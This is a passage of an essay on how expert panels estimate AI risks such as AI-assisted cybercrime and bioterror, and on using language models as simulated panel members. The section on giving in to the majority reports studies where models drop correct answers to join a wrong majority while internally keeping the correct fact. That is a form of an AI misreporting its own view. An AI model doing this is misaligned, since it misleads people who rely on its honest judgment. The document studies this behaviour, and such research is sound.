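| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
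| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

An organiser who had run only one group would have reported a narrow range around either about 72 or 38 per cent for the hardest puzzle. Group A had concluded that most criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B had concluded that real attacks are messier than puzzles. The groups were small, with three and two people left by the end, and they differed somewhat from the start. In their first private answers, two of Group B's three members stayed within half a point of the 25 per cent they had just read, while Group A's answers ranged from 27 to 35.

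Discussion still seems to have mattered. A member of Group A raised their estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40 to 55 per cent after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55 and 60. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion gave them reason to think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. That may be good advice, but a group also comes to share a framing this way.

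The order of the puzzles and the 25 per cent starting figure could both have anchored the participants' estimates. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Even so, one expert's final answer fell from 45 per cent on the second puzzle to 40 per cent on the third, which the expert considered merely tedious. The starting figure is the more obvious possible anchor, but no group worked with a different one, so its effect is unknown. In the larger cyber study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in asking experts to review a finished model, and suggest that several experts could build their own first.

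### From test scores to real harm

The link between test scores and harm has been partly checked twice, both times in biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 per cent for 2028, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

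A person can consistently hold both estimates only if they give the AI result at most a 20 per cent chance (0.3/1.5) of arriving in time. A higher chance would put the overall risk above 0.3 per cent. Splitting the question is useful here because a reader who knows that the result has arrived can use the 1.5 per cent estimate directly, even though the panel was wrong about the date.

Later forecasters did not give a higher estimate. After August 2025 the institute surveyed 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about a nearly identical risk in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3 per cent, the same as before the AI result. Perhaps the earlier panel had exaggerated how much the result would matter because the question drew attention to it. The later respondents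 may also have differed from the earlier panel, or have known the published 0.3 per cent and stayed close to it. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of those with only the internet to complete three core tasks, and 27 per cent of those who could also use AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters' medians were 8 and 16 per cent. These groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is less certain than the finding that forecasters overestimated success overall.

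Forecasters expected AI to pass the test later than it did, and to help beginners more than it did. An organiser who describes an AI system only by its test scores encourages forecasters to overestimate how much it helps beginners. The trial used systems from mid-2025 and provides little evidence about what today's stronger ones can do, but it is still a better reference point than a puzzle.

After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of the middle half of their answers narrowed considerably. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the result and those forecasts may each have caused some of the narrowing.

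### Who answers

Researchers have measured how much AI risk estimates depend on who gives them, though mostly without setting out to. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers. The respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Each cluster's views resemble a stock framing, because respondents who agreed with one of its claims, such as that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, tended to agree with the others.

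Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The overall average was 3.13, or slight agreement, but safety researchers were only about 9 per cent of the sample. If they had been half of it, the average would have been about 2.4, or disagreement, even with the same individual answers. Most of the safety researchers had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their average may not represent their whole field.

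Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety concepts. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the worry or the knowledge came first.

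Recruitment has shaped other panels as well. The 2022 tournament's experts, many of whom had links to effective altruism, put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent. LEAP's experts in 2026 said 15 per cent, even assuming rapid AI progress. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people to their Delphi survey, and 163 of them completed it. The other panellists nominated themselves through a public form or came from the researchers' professional networks. The researchers suspect that volunteers worry more than other experts.

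They also suspect that specialists are especially worried about their own subject, but their data include a counterexample. Specialists in people's overreliance on AI ranked it only twentieth of the 24 risks by severity, while it came eighth when the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns. A panel of these specialists would have given a minister different priorities from a panel of outsiders, with less concern about overreliance.

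The effect of reputation on AI risk estimates is still conjecture. Field describes a tribal debate with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", and an expert who fears both labels might well choose a figure in the middle. Anonymity should reduce this pressure, but participants in the Delphi survey could sign the published paper as authors, and most did. Nobody has asked whether any of them moved an odd-looking estimate closer to their colleagues' to protect their reputation. The closest evidence is the COVID-19 study in which some forecasters admitted misreporting their beliefs, but they earned money for matching another team, and AI researchers usually don't have that motive.

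Well-known estimates may also anchor panellists. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and Yann LeCun's estimate of practically zero, and many panellists will have seen such numbers before they answer a questionnaire. No experiment has measured how strongly public AI risk figures anchor panellists. An organiser could easily test this by showing half of the panel the tournament experts' estimate of a 3 per cent chance of extinction and the other half the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent.

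### A protocol for an AI risk panel

Suppose a government wants to know the chance that AI-assisted cybercrime will do at least $100 billion of damage in a single year before 2036. The following protocol uses 24 people to estimate it. Nobody has tested the whole protocol, and much of the evidence for its parts comes from research on other topics.

1. **Recruit by quota.** Invite six people each from machine learning, practical cybersecurity, AI safety research and forecasting. Draw names at random from conference programmes and staff lists, because fame and nominations by colleagues did not identify the most accurate people in the reef trial. Field's results show how far the balance between groups can move an average. Publish how many people refused.
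2. **Split the wording.** Ask half of each quota for the probability by fixed years, and the other half for the years at which the probability reaches fixed levels, with "never" as an allowed answer. That choice alone moved AI researchers' median date by 17 years. With twelve people on each side only a large gap will stand out, but a large gap is what the government needs to hear about.
3. **Collect private answers before showing any numbers.** Panellists give their headline estimate, then estimate the number of attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage at three levels of AI ability. Half of them do this in the reverse order, to reveal whether one task anchors the other. The twelve estimates, the headline question and seven test questions make twenty, about a day's work. The test questions should resolve within a year, like the next official figure for cybercrime losses. Show any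 baseline only afterwards, since the malware panel's first answers clustered around theirs.
4. **Describe AI by what people have done with it.** Give the results of trials with real users beside the test scores, because forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Shuffle the three levels, so that nobody feels obliged to go up each time.
5. **Discuss in four separate groups of six.** Mix the backgrounds in each group and let no group hear another until the end. One group in the malware workshop would have hidden a disagreement of more than 30 percentage points. Circulate everyone's reasons, including those of people in the middle, and any relevant facts, but not the median. Adding a fact improved accuracy in RAND's experiments, while panellists followed even invented medians. Let the person furthest from the rest speak first, since a single dissenter makes it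 easier for others to disagree.
6. **Ask again privately, on a blank form.** The IDEA protocol also keeps the second answer private, and a blank form makes it easier to tell conviction from haste.
7. **Publish more than one number.** Average the panellists' probability distributions by a rule fixed in advance, and print the geometric mean of the odds beside the result, since the two differed sixfold for the camps in the AI project. Add the spread of the first answers, which RAND found to be a better guide to accuracy than the later one, and the results for each quota and each discussion group. If the headline estimate and the total from the four factors are far apart, print both and say which factor accounts for most of the gap.
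8. **Repeat it a year later with the same people and the same words.** Score the test questions, and ask which published forecasts the panellists have read in the meantime. Changes in the AI Impacts survey were more reliable than the dates themselves, and LEAP could show who had moved only because the same people answered twice.

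## Language models as panel members

Organisers who repeat a panel every year have to pay the same experts again, and some may no longer have time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a cheaper alternative. Organisers describe an imaginary expert to the model, ask what that expert would answer, and repeat this until they have a panel.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives the reasons for trying language models as panel members. Human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and a field such as cybercrime. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of estimates for the cybercrime models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, far more than nine human experts could supply.

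*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is the most thorough test of the idea. Each panel has five personas, short descriptions of a role such as malware analyst or compliance officer. A model answers separately as each persona and gives reasons. Another copy of the model summarises the numbers and arguments anonymously, and the five personas answer again. A three-round survey of human experts usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz reran the malware workshop with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in five minutes, for $1.69.

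Language models could also rerun a panel with one thing changed. In a 2019 study, 22 experts forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated it with GPT-5.1 and added more recent observations, the medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. The speed is useful, but the size of the fall is suspicious. The new observations covered at most six years, during which each ice sheet's contribution stayed within about 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend. Yet the median for 2300 under strong warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A figure close to zero may have acted as an anchor. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that such a panel can take in new evidence, not that its forecasts moved by the right amount.

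### How alike the simulated experts are

Five personas played by one model draw on the same training text. If most writing about desalination mentions the fall in solar prices, a simulated engineer and a simulated economist will probably both start from it.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but their errors are still highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for shared error, no number of such models would be worth more than 1.3 independent forecasters. That estimate is too low, because unforeseeable events cause all forecasters to miss together. Metaculus's own forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. Even if all of the human error was unavoidable,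 the models' remaining errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5, so no number of them would be worth more than two independent forecasters.

The models seem to have learned some of these errors from people. Spiro compared how far the models and the human forecasters overestimated or underestimated events in five subject areas. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release in 2022, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, although that figure rests on only five data points.

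More accurate language models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. It also found that the more accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

Personas add some variety to a model's answers. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and found that a one-sentence job description widened the range of opinions more than anything added to it. Age, income and a 150-word life story added little, and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives did almost nothing. Adding new personas worked better than describing the old ones in more detail. However, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that adding more personas did not stop answers to personality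 and moral questions from clustering.

The choice of roles also affects how closely a model's errors correlate across them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model judged claims as an advocate, a subject expert and a sceptic. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's but 0.52 with the sceptic's, and the latter figure fell below 0.4 on two of the harder sets of claims. An organiser who can use only one model should probably include a sceptic among its roles.

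### Known answers and human answers

A simulated panel that matches a human one is reassuring only if the humans are right. A model trained on the same literature the experts learned from may reproduce their mistakes, so the tests in *Scalable Delphi* should be sorted by whether copying the experts could explain the result.

Copying can't explain the best results. Three published tests of hacking ability each list scores for 10 to 23 AI systems. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time, showed the personas the other scores with a description of each system, and asked for the missing score. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the mean of the other scores.

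These answers were facts, so the models had no expert opinion to imitate. Two of the three tests also came out after the models' training data ended. For the third, the researchers asked the models to recall scores without any help, and the errors were about three to four times as large.

The task is still very different from forecasting harm, because nobody can give a panel on cybercrime in 2035 a table of the damage in similar futures. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions of the systems and tests, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels relied heavily on knowing which AI systems are better than others. The personas' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. The personas answered these questions only once, so the high correlations don't show whether feedback helps.

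The same objection applies to the comparisons with human panels. The malware and ransomware studies appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have copied those experts' answers, but they could have learned from the same security reports as the experts. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups. The human groups were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B on average.

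The models may have been trained on the original sea-level study, but they didn't reproduce its results. Both gave medians of about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, compared with 120 for the human experts, and nobody will know for decades which is closer.

In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human experts' on most probabilities but diverged on quantities. The table gives the panels' median second-round answers for the most capable AI they considered.

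| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1, so the forecast depends heavily on which model an organiser picks. Barrett and colleagues ran a simulated panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much the same personas. The quantities it estimated were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts', and its total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of theirs.

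### Persona, model and wording

In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz measured how much forecasts varied with the choice of persona and model. In the first round, forecasts differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same persona. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Each panel used a single model, so neither model saw the other's forecasts. An organiser who ran only one of the panels would have seen near unanimity and missed the 4.4-point gap between models.

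Question wording could matter far more. One question asked for the mean ransom over all successful attacks, and the briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. In each panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts had started from $550,000, as the question's writers intended. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the median first answer for the weakest AI rose from under $200,000 to $575,000 in both panels.

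Before that correction, one persona in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After feedback that one expert was notably higher, the persona moved toward the median, lowering its answer to $275,000 with the comment "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The matching persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly explained why the others were lower.

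Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity because the models disagreed with the humans. Researchers have less reason to check for ambiguity in questions where the two agree, so correcting only the questions where they disagree will make models look more like experts than they are.

How much the wording of a prompt matters depends on the question. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh asked six models to answer three questions from an American election survey under many defensible prompts. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 2.5 times as much of the variation as any other choice, including the model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The simulated voters also exaggerated the gap between the parties. On the better-worded questions, the gap was about twice as wide as in the real survey, which looks like a stock framing of what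 each party's voters think.

Experimenters can therefore get almost any result by choosing the set-up. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested anchoring in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Some combinations produced strong, human-like anchoring, some produced none, and in others the answers moved away from the anchor. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their models, prompts and analysis before they start. Organisers of simulated panels have the same reason to do so, because they can try another set-up in minutes.

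### Giving in to the majority

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, ran a version of Asch's experiment on 11 models. Each model answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions alone, and again after six other agents had given the same wrong answer. Five of the larger models abandoned an average of 23.5 per cent of the answers they had got right alone, and 31.3 per cent when the six had been right in earlier rounds. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen2 gave in 95 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a version ten times larger.

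These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger, but the tendency has not disappeared. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had dropped an answer to join a majority. All four still represented the fact behind the original answer, even after the researchers removed that answer from the models' input. In two of the models, strengthening this representation brought the original answer back. The agents had changed their answers but kept the grounds for the old ones, so a vote count at the end of such a discussion overstates the agreement.

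Feedback seems to work better between different models. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Groups of three different models improved by about 4 per cent, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The gain was small, and with four comparisons in the study, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 7 per cent of the time.

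Averaging also works better with a mixture of models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four models, though its score is probably inflated because the researchers chose it using the same questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. A mixture can't help much when the models' forecasts are very similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts of football matches had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.005 over a typical model's.

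### People and models together

Some organisers keep the human experts and use models for part of the work. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026), researchers randomly divided 50 panellists into two groups, which rated 28 statements about RNA medicines. For one group, people rewrote the statements that fell short of 75 per cent agreement. For the other, an AI system rewrote them and two researchers checked its work. The share of statements that passed rose from 71 to 93 per cent with human rewriting and from 46 to 86 per cent with AI rewriting, though the AI group started lower and so had more room to rise.

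Neither figure measures accuracy. A writer can raise agreement by making a statement clearer or vaguer. The reviewers made only four small edits to the AI system's text, three of which deleted a sentence beginning with "However".

Speed and Metwally (2025) found in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions of six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. They limited the model to public sources from the time of each statement, but its training data may have included the statements. The 95 per cent also measures agreement with the experts, not whether they were right.

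Panellists may also consult a chatbot on their own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when its instructions made it overconfident. If everyone on a panel asks the same assistant, each forecaster may improve while the panel loses some of the variety that makes averaging useful. Spiro looked for this effect on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, and found that forecasts did not shift toward the models' answers beyond the general movement toward the truth. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models they might have copied. Organisers could collect a first answer before panellists use any model, and later ask which models they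 used.

The safest use of simulated panels may be to test a questionnaire before any expert sees it. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, compared older models with six security professionals and found that the simulated answers varied less and clustered around the middle of the scale. They recommend models for trying out surveys and suggesting hypotheses, not for replacing experts. All five GPT-5.1 personas noticed that the briefing for the ransom question was inconsistent, so a trial run costing a few dollars would have exposed the problem before nine experts spent time on it. Passing a trial run doesn't show that a question is sound, though, because people may still interpret a wording differently even if every model reads it the same way.
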